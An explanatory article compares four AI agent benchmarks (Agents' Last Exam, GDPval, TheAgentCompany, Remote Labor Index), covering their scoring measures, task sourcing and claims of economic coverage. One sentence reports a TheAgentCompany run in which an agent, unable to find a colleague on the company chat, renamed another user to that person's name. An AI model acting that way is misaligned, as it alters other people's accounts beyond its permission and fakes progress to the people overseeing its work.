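# Agents' Last Exam compared with GDPval, TheAgentCompany and the Remote Labor Index

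## What each benchmark is and what its score counts

Agents' Last Exam (ALE) is a benchmark of professional computer work that the University of California, Berkeley released in June 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare different AI systems on the same work. ALE tests AI agents, which are systems that work through a job over many steps, using a computer much as an employee would. Its tasks come from 55 fields, including circuit design and legal billing. ALE follows three similar benchmarks: TheAgentCompany (December 2024), OpenAI's GDPval (September 2025) and the Remote Labor Index (October 2025). All four report a headline percentage, but whether it makes sense to compare these percentages depends first on what each one is a percentage of.

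### Models, harnesses and agents

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, is usually the part with the well-known name. It takes in text and images and produces text, but it cannot open a spreadsheet or save a drawing on its own. The harness is ordinary software that lets the model do these things. It supplies tools (a command line, a browser, sometimes a whole desktop with mouse and keyboard), keeps a record of the job so far, and runs a loop in which the model picks an action and the harness carries it out, then returns the result so the model can pick the next one. The loop ends when the model stops or time runs out. The deliverable is the file or files that the agent had to produce.

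An agent is therefore a model paired with a harness, and Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who built ALE, list their results by pair, such as Codex (OpenAI's harness) with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code (Anthropic's) with Opus 4.7. The harness can affect the score a good deal, so naming only the model leaves out part of what produced it. In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4o in two harnesses. It completed 8.6% of the tasks in OpenHands, where a single agent does the whole job, and 4.0% in OWL RolePlay, where a separate helper agent browses the web and often failed to pick up where it had left off.

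### The four benchmarks, oldest first

A team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released TheAgentCompany in December 2024. Its 175 tasks take place inside a fictional software start-up with internal websites for code, shared documents, project tracking and chat, and with colleagues played by a language model. In one finance task, the agent must fill in a section of a US tax form for the company. It must find the figures in two data files, consult the official instructions, and message the finance director on the company chat about two ambiguous questions. The agent earns five points for getting all sixteen questions on the form right and three for asking the right person.

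OpenAI published GDPval on September 25, 2025. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, but the launch scores come from a "gold subset" of 220. Each task consists of a written request, often with reference files, and the deliverable an experienced professional made in response (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The deliverable may be a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025). The agent gets the same request and files and makes its own version. People from the same occupation then compare the two versions without knowing which is which.

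The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 240 projects, most of them past jobs by freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, input files and the freelancer's finished work. In some, the agent must turn sketches into digital floor plans; others call for a video, a logo or a small web game. The team keeps 230 projects private for scoring and has published the other ten.

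ALE is the largest of the four, with 1,490 tasks. Sun and colleagues count task instances, so one machining workflow with eighteen different workpieces counts as eighteen tasks. The launch scores come from the public set, which has 152. Snorkel AI, which helps fund ALE, gives sample tasks on its leaderboard page, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. In one, the agent starts from a circuit schematic and must lay out the circuit board in the design program KiCad, which includes placing the components, routing the connections, adding mounting holes and filling the copper zones. A program then grades the result using a reference output that the agent never sees.

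The best result at each launch was as follows.

| Benchmark | Released | Tasks scored | Best agent at launch | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | December 2024 | 175 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands | Full completion (partial completion) | 24.0% (34.4%) |
| GDPval | September 2025 | 220 | Claude Opus 4.1 in Claude's own interface | Win-or-tie rate | 47.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 230 | Manus, a commercial agent | Automation rate | 2.5% |
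| Agents' Last Exam | June 2026 | 152 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Full-pass rate | 24.0% |

The first three rows describe what agents could do in 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones named there. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a short reference page, still puts scores on that benchmark in the low single digits, which was right at launch but is now out of date. The ALE row is also out of date. The top full-pass rate on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which covers a later edition with 122 public tasks, is 45.9%.

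Readers may also find more than one launch score for TheAgentCompany and for ALE. Xu and colleagues later added Gemini 2.5 Pro to their paper on TheAgentCompany, at 30.3% full completion, but the abstract still gives 24%. Sun and colleagues report 24.0% for ALE in the current version of their paper, while an earlier version gave 26.2% for the same agent on a slightly smaller set of tasks.

### What 50% would mean on each measure

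The full-pass rate, the simplest of the measures, is the share of tasks on which the agent earns full credit, with no partial credit counted. TheAgentCompany calls this "full completion" and requires the agent to pass every checkpoint, or intermediate step that carries points. A score of 50% on ALE's public set would mean that the agent finished 76 of the 152 tasks, but it wouldn't show whether the agent nearly finished the other 76 or produced nothing.

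Each task gets a mark from 0 to 100, with partial credit, and the mean score is the average of these marks. This makes a score of 50 hard to interpret. An agent that did half the tasks perfectly and failed the rest outright would score 50, but so would an agent that got halfway through every task and finished none, which would be less useful to an employer.

TheAgentCompany's "partial completion" looks like a mean score, but Xu and colleagues weighted it to reward finishing. For each task,

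partial completion = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0).

Take the tax form. An agent that answers all sixteen questions correctly but never messages the finance director earns five points out of eight, or 62.5%. The formula halves that to 31.25%, and the other half of the mark is lost because the task is incomplete. It follows that an agent which never finished anything would stay below 50% on partial completion however close it came, whereas on a plain average it could score 90. The formula also runs backwards. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 24.0% full completion and 34.4% partial completion, then on average it earned 2 × 34.4 − 24.0 = 44.8% of the available points. That 44.8% is the nearer relative of ALE's mean score, and it is ten points higher than the figure Xu and colleagues published. (Nearer, but still no match, since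 on many ALE tasks one failed precondition wipes out all partial credit.)

GDPval's win-or-tie rate is instead a share of comparisons. For each of the 220 tasks, OpenAI took three outputs from every model and had three graders compare each output with the professional's work, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A score of 50% would mean that graders rated the agent's work as good as or better than the professional's in half of those comparisons. This is a little short of parity because ties count in the agent's favor. Two equally good professionals compared in the same way would each score above 50% if graders called any ties.

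An agent's legal brief can be usable and still lose on GDPval because the other brief was better. A win or tie shows only that an expert thought the work at least as good as what one particular professional had handed in, and the work may still contain errors. You therefore can't convert a win-or-tie rate into a full-pass rate from the published percentages. According to OpenAI's launch page, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat people in "just under half the tasks", which fits the 47.6% figure, but a sentence in the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues says models did so in just over half.

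The Remote Labor Index's automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators judge that the agent's deliverable completes the job at least as well as the freelancer's. A deliverable meets this standard if a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Manus scored 2.5%, or about six of the 230 private projects.

Mazeika and colleagues also added up the value of the successful projects, using the freelancers' own prices. Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. That is 1.2% of the value but 2.5% of the projects, so the projects Manus completed successfully were cheaper than average.

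The Remote Labor Index's automation rate is similar to GDPval's win-or-tie rate, but the two combine evaluators' verdicts differently. Mazeika and colleagues describe the automation rate as the probability of a win or tie against the human baseline. They settle each project by majority vote among three evaluators, while GDPval's figure averages individual verdicts. If one evaluator in three sided with the agent on every task, the agent would score 33% by GDPval's method and zero by majority vote. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, so the majority vote probably changed the 2.5% automation rate very little. GDPval's graders agreed only 71% of the time, so the choice of method would matter more there.

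### One agent, two headlines

ALE reports both a mean score and a full-pass rate, which can give quite different impressions of the same work. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of a model family OpenAI released in July 2026, averaged 53.6 out of 100 on the 152 public tasks and fully passed 30.6% of them. These figures come from *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, which co-leads ALE.

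Tasks with full marks contribute 30.6 points to the average. The remaining 23.0 points are partial credit from the 69.4% of tasks that Sol did not fully pass. Dividing 23.0 by 0.694 gives about 33, so Sol earned on average about a third of the marks on those tasks. This partial credit reflects real progress, and researchers have good reason to track it, but a client could not do much with a partly finished circuit board.

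In its release announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI reported the mean score on ALE and gave no full-pass rate. OpenAI wrote that Sol "sets a new high of 53.6", 13.1 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but the results table in the same announcement gives Sol 52.7% without explaining the difference. Using the mean score is defensible, since the ALE team publishes it too. The percent sign is unfortunate, because most readers of the table will assume that Sol completes about half of the tasks, when it completes fewer than a third.

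The mix-up gets worse when the scores come from two sources. Comparing Sol's 53.6 with the 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in the launch table mixes two measures and makes it look as though OpenAI more than doubled performance with one release. The gain is a respectable six points or so on either measure: the full-pass rate rose from 24.0% to 30.6%, and the mean score in OpenAI's own results table rose from 46.9% to 52.7%.

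The two measures can also rank agents differently. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the later edition, GPT-5.6 Sol has a slightly higher full-pass rate than MiniMax M3.1 Flash running in the same harness (30.3% against 29.5%), but a much lower mean score (48.4 against 58.9). MiniMax's model finishes about as many tasks and gets considerably further on the ones it does not finish.

### What the launch results leave open

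The launch scores are, if anything, more puzzling once you know what each one counts. TheAgentCompany and ALE both launched with a score of 24.0% on nearly the same measure, but their agents were a year and a half apart, and few people would conclude that Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 was as capable as GPT-5.5 in 2026. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared within weeks of each other, and both compared agents' work with a professional's. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took both tests, yet the best result was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a factor of nineteen. Differences in voting and averaging are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The agents could be far better at some tasks, such as writing a legal brief, than at others, such as drawing a floor plan. The gap could also come from the tasks the benchmarks' makers chose, the tools they allowed and the standard they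 set for finished work, or from both the agents and the tests.

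## Where the tasks come from and what they leave out

All four benchmarks present their tasks as real work, or as close to it as a test can get. To turn a job into a test, somebody has to write down the whole request, gather the files, remove private names and decide in advance what a good result looks like. These steps are often the hard part for a person at work, but an agent taking the test never faces them. The four teams started with different material and changed it in different ways, so some of their tasks resemble real jobs more closely than others.

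### How a project becomes an ALE task

Most ALE tasks start from work that somebody has already done. In a talk that Snorkel AI published, the organizers refer to "real blueprints from real factories, real datasets from real research labs". Sun and colleagues describe five gates that an expert's old project must pass to become a task in the benchmark.

An advisory committee of practitioners first recruits specialists who routinely do the work. Sun and colleagues count more than 250 industry experts in one place and more than 300 in another, but most of the institutions in their list of affiliations are universities. The list also includes Goldman Sachs, AstraZeneca and two high schools. Some of what ALE treats as professional practice is therefore research, and its hardest tier includes several calculations from solid-state physics.

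At the second gate, the expert uploads a past project through a web portal. The project should have taken days or weeks of professional work. AI tools on the portal help the expert refine the proposal until it has five parts: a description, the input files, the software to use, the expected deliverable and a way to evaluate it. Reviewers then rate the proposal as they would for an academic conference, from major revision to strong accept, and send weaker proposals back.

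Engineers build tasks from the proposals that pass the earlier checks. They set up the software, write the grading program and try the task out. If they find a gap, the system emails the expert. Finally, a committee of experts checks that the contributor's own answer is correct, that the grader's tolerances are neither impossibly tight nor too loose, and that the description contains enough information to reach the answer.

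Sun and colleagues apply three rules when choosing tasks. The first, representativeness, requires a task to match current practice, including the choice of software. Architects would normally use SolidWorks or Rhino to turn a flat blueprint into a 3D model, so a task that requires AutoCAD for this is a poor one. The second, complexity, rules out small jobs such as applying a color filter in the video editor DaVinci Resolve. Moving a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race qualifies because the agent has to track the animal, cut it out, place it in the new scene and match the colors. The third, verifiability, requires a result that a program can check, or at least a clear rubric that refers to something measurable.

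One finished ALE task comes from manufacturing. Companies that make plastic parts simulate how molten plastic fills a mold to help them decide on tooling and machine settings. In ALE's version, the agent opens a prepared project in the simulation program Moldex3D, applies settings supplied in a file, runs the analysis and enters pressures, times and weights in a template that lists every number required. The software and procedure are real, but the task leaves out choosing the settings, which is normally why an engineer runs such a simulation. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 earned less than half the marks, partly because it estimated some figures instead of taking them from the finished simulation.

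ALE's 1,490 task instances consist of 960 that outside contributors submitted and 530 that the team commissioned. When Sun and colleagues published these figures, 150 instances were public, 1,017 were private and 323, more than a fifth of the advertised total, had yet to pass the fifth gate, final quality control. That left 1,167 finished tasks. The launch scores aren't affected, since they come from the public set. Sun and colleagues also give 960 as the number of task workflows, the procedures from which they derive the instances, and it would be quite a coincidence if both counts were right.

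Sun and colleagues also write that every task comes from a real project that a practitioner had completed, which is probably too strong. A commissioned task could be an old project that the team paid for, but an expert could equally have made it to order. They say that some tasks take their inputs or reference answers from published papers, public datasets and technical standards. In one radiology task, for example, the agent gets nine chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, each with two competing annotations, and must decide which annotation is better. People who prepare medical datasets do this kind of work, but they may never have done this particular job.

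### Bought, written and invented tasks

The Remote Labor Index takes its tasks from arguably the most realistic source, because clients had paid for most of the work. Mazeika and colleagues advertised on Upwork in each of 43 categories and bought samples of past projects from the people they hired. The 358 freelancers were experienced, with average earnings of $23,364 on the platform, and received $15 to $200 per sample. They supplied 550 projects, most of which the team dropped during review. The final 240 also include work the team found online and used with its creator's permission, and a handful of commissioned pieces.

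Each professional also reported what the job had earned. The median was $200, but a few large projects, including one worth $22,500, raised the mean to about $633. The benchmark's dollar totals are based on these self-reported prices, some of which are the professionals' estimates of a fair fee for doing the work again.

Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing and some related categories, reasoning that AI could already do many of those jobs and that including them would reveal little. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but it probably makes the automation rate lower than it would be for a random sample of freelance work.

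For GDPval, OpenAI recruited experts first and then asked them for tasks. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, contributors needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had fourteen on average. They also had to pass a video interview and a background check, complete training and take a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each expert based both the request and the deliverable on their own work. A language model flagged obvious problems, such as a task that seemed to take only five minutes. After that, at least three people reviewed every task, including someone from the same occupation who confirmed that a colleague could complete it with the information provided.

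Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval's tasks rest on "actual work product". In a review for the research group Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) instead class them as tasks that experts devised, and judge the Remote Labor Index somewhat more realistic for that reason. Both descriptions seem fair. In one GDPval task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to compile a report on an insurance claim from two field reports and a set of AI-generated images. The situation may well come from someone's career, but the case file was invented. Occupational experts still rated such tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for how well they represent the job.

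TheAgentCompany's tasks are the furthest from any actual job. Twenty computer science students, software engineers and project managers, all co-authors of the paper, wrote them in just over two months. Xu and colleagues put the total effort at about 3,000 hours, or roughly 17 hours per task. The writers consulted O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their duties, drew on their own experience and brainstormed with language models. They then filled the websites of the benchmark's imaginary company with data, some of it from real software projects.

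The quality checks on TheAgentCompany's tasks were thorough, but they mostly established that each task worked. For instance, the writer had to supply a screenshot to prove that a correct solution earned full marks, and someone else reviewed the points for each step. These checks don't show that people do the tasks for a living. Xu and colleagues concede that, because so much of the content came from introspection, there may be "some disconnect" with the work companies really do.

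### What disappears on the way

By the time an agent sees a task, the surroundings of the original job have mostly gone.

| Benchmark | The request | Whom the agent can ask | What surrounds the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Clear enough that a person would not need to go back to the requester | Simulated colleagues | A company's shared files, code, project tracker and chat |
| GDPval | Full context in the prompt | Nobody | Reference files, in about two thirds of tasks |
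| Remote Labor Index | A complete brief in a standard format | Nobody | The project's input files |
| Agents' Last Exam | A complete description, which experts have checked | Nobody | The task's input files and software |

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much a clear brief helps. They shortened GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the short versions, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The experiment probably understates the difficulty of unclear briefs, because a capable worker could recover much of the missing detail by reading the files. That would not be possible if the client had not decided what they wanted.

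Expert graders rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear as they would expect at work, and only 8% as underspecified, so they didn't find the instructions unrealistically clear. But Patwardhan and colleagues list the precision of the prompts among GDPval's limitations, since in real life it often takes effort to find out what a task involves. Both views can be right if much of that effort comes before anyone writes a clear request.

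The Remote Labor Index leaves out almost all client feedback. It excludes work that depends on contact with a client, such as tutoring, and its standard prompt included the instruction "Do not ask any questions." In one of the included projects, the agent has to produce six furniture layouts for an apartment, pick a "final" one and draw detailed plans for it. On an ordinary job, the client would choose the final layout.

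None of the benchmarks lets the agent revise its work after submitting it, which makes the tests harder than real work in one respect. A freelancer who sends a logo in the wrong shade of blue can quickly fix it when the client complains, while an agent that makes the same mistake may fail the task. Clear briefs probably raise scores and the lack of feedback probably lowers them, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

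Only TheAgentCompany has colleagues for the agent to talk to, so some of the failures seen there could not have occurred on the other three benchmarks. In one run, the agent needed to question someone but could not find them on the company chat, so it changed another user's name to that person's. An agent that does this could still do very well on GDPval, where the prompt already contains whatever a colleague might have said.

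Long-running context is harder to put into a test. An employee knows the company's policies, what the boss rejected last month and which supplier always delivers late. Brand and Burnham note that benchmark tasks lack this context, and that removing private information from the files may simplify the tasks further. They think the missing context matters less for the Remote Labor Index, because a freelancer typically starts with a brief and a folder of files. By the same reasoning, it should matter more for GDPval and for much of ALE, whose contributors often work inside an organization for years.

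Tasks can also go out of date. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks assume a date that has already passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, as though that period still lay ahead. An agent with web access can now look up what happened, which is a much easier job than the one the expert intended.

### What a checkable answer costs

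ALE's verifiability rule also excludes tasks that let the agent decide what to make. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam*, an article that invites experts to contribute, states, "Open-ended work with infinite valid outputs is not suitable." Sun and colleagues give the example of "Design an RPG game with monsters" (an RPG is a role-playing game), which they reject because it gives a grader nothing objective to check. They accept a task in which the agent rebuilds an existing game, *mota.exe*, in the program RPGMaker XP, because a grader can run the same sequence of moves in both versions and compare the maps, the characters' attributes and the events.

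The accepted task tests whether the agent can use the tool, study an existing game closely and get many details right. It doesn't test whether the agent could come up with a game worth playing, or notice that a level is boring and cut it. Copying a game isn't necessarily easier than designing one, because the agent can't leave out the parts it does badly.

Three of the five sample tasks that Sun and colleagues describe in detail come from other creative fields: music, video and animation. They are realistic enough, because professionals do all of these things, but in each one the agent again works toward a result that somebody else has already chosen. It transcribes an orchestral recording into a printed score, places a filmed bird against a new background to match a reference image, and makes a 3D character repeat a singer's movements from a video.

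The Remote Labor Index includes a kind of task that ALE excludes. One of its projects is to make an original web game called "Mega Merge", in which players combine falling objects into bigger ones. The brief is specific about controls and file size, but it also requires relaxing music and a "satisfying" sound when an object drops, so many different games would meet it. The index can include this project because people judge the result. Mazeika and colleagues found in early trials that detailed checklists were often not enough to judge work like design.

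Grading by people also limits which tasks a benchmark can include. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues had to exclude jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results, and anything that evaluators could not view in a web browser. TheAgentCompany relies mostly on programs for grading, as ALE does, and has similar limits. Xu and colleagues say that the need for automatic grading kept their tasks fairly simple and ruled out creative work such as thinking up new products.

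ALE does not fully follow its rule even in the game example. In the benchmark's version of the *mota.exe* task, the grader shows screenshots to a vision model and asks it yes-or-no questions, such as whether the map layout matches the original. These questions are much narrower than whether the game is any good, but the result still depends on the model's judgment as well as on a program.

### What saturation would show

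A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Sun and colleagues claim that saturating a benchmark like ALE would indicate that AI can perform the underlying professional workflows well enough for "real industrial adoption".

Agents' Last Exam (ALE) argues that AI systems have passed many well-known tests but have had surprisingly little effect on economic output. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the tests, which they say seldom measure long, valuable pieces of professional work. They also argue that once a field has a widely used test with checkable answers, developers concentrate on it, progress speeds up and deployment often follows. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures that played this role in computer vision. ALE is meant to provide a comparable test for finance, law and manufacturing, which have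 lacked one.

Other teams claim less for their benchmarks. Mazeika and colleagues warn that an agent with a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index could still be worse than people at the kinds of work the index leaves out. Xu and colleagues caution against using TheAgentCompany to judge whether a particular job is at risk, because it covers only some of the tasks within each job.

Brand and Burnham's review is the most direct challenge to the idea that saturation would show agents can take over professional work. It appeared in February 2026, four months before ALE, so it does not discuss ALE. It covers GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law from the company Mercor. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained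 for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole job. If the benchmarks are saturated, they expect a change like the one coding agents have brought to programming, with people spending less time on the work itself and more on planning, delegating and checking.

APEX-Agents is the most useful comparison for ALE because its tasks are designed to imitate some of the clutter of real work. Each task comes with irrelevant material, including duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients. Brand and Burnham think this probably helps, but they can't say how realistic the artificial clutter is. The agent still gets one prompt and submits one result, with no wider business around the task.

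Most of this also applies to ALE. Its agents work from a single description, submit their work once, and have no client or colleague to consult. In some ways its tasks are tidier than those in APEX-Agents, since the input files are in their own folder and a committee has confirmed that the agent has all the context it needs. Although its tasks are still self-contained, ALE improves on GDPval by including specialist software, which Patwardhan and colleagues mostly had to leave out. Its stricter grading also avoids another of Brand and Burnham's concerns, that human graders may judge by superficial features.

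GDPval's record is another reason for caution. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro was winning or tying 74% of its GDPval comparisons with professionals by February 2026. Sun and colleagues still described AI's economic impact as muted when they released ALE that June. If good results on professional deliverables were enough for adoption, one might have expected a larger impact by then.

Sun and colleagues could reply that GDPval's tasks are shorter and need less specialist software, so success on ALE would mean more. They could also say that four months is very little time. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and airplanes took years or even decades to spread through the economy, because rules, habits and procedures had to change first. This is a fair defense, but it makes the claim difficult to test, because economic statistics can't distinguish a capable agent that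 companies have not yet adopted from an incapable one.

If Sun and colleagues are right that developers improve agents fastest on work with checkable answers, agents should learn to rebuild games sooner than to design good ones. A high ALE score would then overstate how well an agent does the parts of the same profession that no program can grade.

How far the two sides disagree depends on what "adoption" means. If it means that companies give agents well-defined pieces of work and check the results, then Brand and Burnham expect much the same thing, and a saturated ALE would be good evidence for it across an unusually wide range of software. But Sun and colleagues also say that passing these exams shows an agent's "readiness to carry out sustained, economically valuable work in that profession", and ALE's tasks don't support that broader claim. A plastics manufacturer could reasonably give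 such an agent the mold simulation and expect the right numbers back. The manufacturer would still need an engineer to decide which settings to simulate and to notice when the customer had asked for the wrong part.

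## How much of the economy each benchmark covers

A high score is weak evidence about any kind of work that the benchmark leaves out, and all four benchmarks leave out a great deal. Sun and colleagues nevertheless claim that ALE covers 55 of 55 professional fields, compared with 16 for GDPval and 14 for the Remote Labor Index. The strength of that claim depends on who drew up the list of 55 fields and how they did it.

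### SOC and O*NET

The list starts from two US government resources. One is the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which gives every occupation a numeric code. Its 2018 edition sorts jobs into 23 major groups, then 98 minor groups, 459 broad occupations and 867 detailed occupations. Official employment and wage statistics use the same codes, so anyone with an occupation's code can look up how many people do the job and what they earn.

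O*NET, which TheAgentCompany draws on, describes what people in each occupation do at work. It splits some SOC occupations into narrower ones, so its *Occupation Data* file has 1,016 rows, each with a code, a title and a short description. It has detailed data, such as typical tasks, activities and software, for 923 of them. Most of the others are military jobs or catch-all categories such as "Surgeons, All Other".

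### How ALE arrived at 55 fields

Sun and colleagues wanted work that meets three conditions: people can produce the main result at a computer, it takes expertise in the field, and a grader can check the result objectively. They screened all 1,016 O*NET entries for such work by giving GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, one fixed prompt with each occupation's description, tasks, activities and examples of software. After they merged entries that share an SOC code, 117 codes remained.

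They then grouped these codes by field, method and type of output, with a language model and human experts helping on borderline cases. A code could go into several groups if the occupation combined separable kinds of work. This produced 51 of ALE's fields, which the paper usually calls subdomains. The team added four more for newer kinds of digital work that SOC 2018 does not list, drawing on sources such as plans and reports from the US National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. The 55 subdomains belong to 13 broader domains.

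A subdomain is much wider than an occupation. Biomolecular Structure & Design, for instance, includes computational chemists, structural biologists, protein designers, bioinformaticians and synthetic biologists. The difference is easy to miss because the 55 subdomains have several names. Sun and colleagues also call them subfields and industries, and Berkeley RDI has described them as "55 non-physical occupations".

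The 117 codes are about 13% of SOC's 867 detailed occupations. Much of the remaining 87% is presumably physical work, which no computer-based test could include. But the three conditions also exclude computer work whose results nobody can check objectively, so the open-ended work that ALE rejects as ungradable isn't part of the total its coverage is measured against. ALE's 55 out of 55 means that it covers everything one small language model classified as gradable computer work, plus the four additions.

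### How the other teams chose

Patwardhan and colleagues chose GDPval's occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product: professional services, health care, finance, manufacturing, government, information, real estate, retail, and wholesale. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, estimated as the number of workers times average pay. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance, and frequency. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled each task as digital or not.

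The 44 occupations chosen for GDPval earn a combined $3 trillion a year. This is the closest that any of the four benchmarks comes to an economic total, but it includes pay for work that GDPval doesn't test. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the 220 public tasks cover 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks, or 14%. (The 1,470 are probably the tasks of the 44 occupations alone, since O*NET as a whole has several times as many.) Because of the quota of five occupations per sector, the sixth-ranked occupation in a large sector is left out even if its total wages exceed those of every occupation chosen from a small sector.

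Xu and colleagues used almost the same calculation for TheAgentCompany, with median pay instead of the average, but their benchmark is much narrower. General and operations managers, registered nurses, software developers and financial managers all ranked high. The team excluded nursing and other physical jobs, then chose a software company as the setting because many of the remaining jobs could appear there together. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, project management, data science, administration, human resources and finance. The finance tasks are those of a software start-up, which are very different from work in banking or insurance.

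For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues started from Upwork's list of 64 categories of freelance work. Of these, 43 met their criteria and 23 appear in the final set. They left out writing and client-facing jobs, and they also dropped most legal categories because the files contain personal information. The most common remaining categories include video, 3D modeling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture.

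The Remote Labor Index considered O*NET but decided against using it. Even O*NET's most detailed activities include items as general as "Read materials to determine needed actions", which nearly any project would involve, so covering many of them would be weak evidence of breadth. Its occupations fit one-off projects badly because they describe the continuing duties of employees. The first objection also weakens one of GDPval's claims to breadth, that its public tasks cover 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities, since one of those activities is "Getting Information".

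To show that the Remote Labor Index is broad, Mazeika and colleagues had a language model sort its tasks and GDPval's into software, research and writing, or anything else. They concluded that their index is far closer to real freelance work. But they represented freelance work by sorting the names of Upwork's categories, so a category with thousands of jobs counted the same as one with a handful. They acknowledge that the actual jobs lean more toward software than the category names do.

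| Benchmark | Starting list | What decided the choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | O*NET occupations | Headcount times median pay, physical jobs dropped, one workplace | Several departments of one software company |
| GDPval | Sectors of the US economy | Over 5% of GDP, then the highest total wages among mostly digital jobs | 44 occupations in nine sectors |
| Remote Labor Index | Upwork's 64 categories | Self-contained remote projects that people can judge in a web browser | 23 categories |
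| Agents' Last Exam | 1,016 O*NET entries | Expert computer work with a checkable result | 55 subdomains in 13 domains |

### ALE's own comparison

Sun and colleagues compared ALE with earlier benchmarks by mapping each one's published categories onto ALE's 55 subdomains, with the help of a language model. GDPval's occupations fell into 16 subdomains (29%), and the Remote Labor Index's freelance categories into 14 (25%). Sun and colleagues also say that 16 earlier benchmarks together leave 13 subdomains uncovered. TheAgentCompany isn't in their table, so it has no comparable figure.

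This comparison favors ALE because its team drew up the 55 subdomains used to measure coverage, then collected tasks to fill all of them. If coverage were measured against GDPval's list of 44 occupations, GDPval would cover all 44 and ALE might well miss some. Work that other benchmarks test outside the 55 subdomains also doesn't count, however many people do it.

The comparison also uses a different method for ALE than for the other benchmarks. It counts ALE's tasks in each subdomain but relies on category names for the others, and those names are a poor guide to the tasks in each category. GDPval's 44 occupations cover only 16 subdomains, so either many of them share a subdomain or the model did not assign some of them to any. Reading the tasks themselves could raise or lower the count.

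The same table lists MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice exam questions, as covering 26 subdomains, ten more than GDPval. Sun and colleagues point out that such tests measure what a model knows rather than what it can do, so the higher count doesn't make MMLU a better test of professional work. Comparing GDPval's 16 subdomains with the 55 in Agents' Last Exam therefore only compares subject labels, because the table counts a profession as covered even if a benchmark only has exam questions on the subject.

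ALE is still broad. One group of 55 public tasks in the launch edition contains exactly one task for each subdomain, so ALE already covers every subdomain it lists. Its claim about how little other benchmarks cover is weaker.

### A second count

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured coverage without using ALE's categories in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* The study came out in March 2026, three months before ALE, so it doesn't include ALE. It is independent of ALE but not of TheAgentCompany, since Zora Wang and Graham Neubig worked on both the study and TheAgentCompany.

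The researchers used all 23 of O*NET's job families, which are broad groups such as legal work or management, including the physical ones. They gave GPT-5 the instructions for each of 10,288 tasks sampled from 43 benchmarks, rather than relying on category names. They also gave it O*NET's families and the occupations within them, and had it pick every branch the task belonged to. People who checked a sample of the results agreed with the model about 90% of the time. Many of the disagreements came from vague tasks, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could count as media work or as computing.

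Wang and colleagues give coverage as percentages, which correspond to whole numbers of job families.

| Benchmark | Sun and colleagues: share of 55 subdomains | Wang and colleagues: share of 23 job families |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 55 (100%) | Not yet released |
| GDPval | 16 (29%) | 11 (47.8%) |
| TheAgentCompany | Not in the table | 7 (30.4%) |
| Remote Labor Index | 14 (25%) | 5 (21.7%) |
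| Earlier benchmarks combined | 42 (76%), from 16 benchmarks | 13 (56.5%), from 43 benchmarks |

GDPval looks considerably broader on the second count, partly because job families are large and a single task is enough to cover one. ALE's table has the same weakness. GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, also reaches 47.8%, even though its questions, unlike the occupations OpenAI chose for GDPval, were not selected to represent the economy.

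The Remote Labor Index's 21.7% coverage figure deserves little weight, because Wang and colleagues could map only nine of its projects. Nearly all the others are private. Those nine alone cover five job families, so the full set of 240 would probably cover more.

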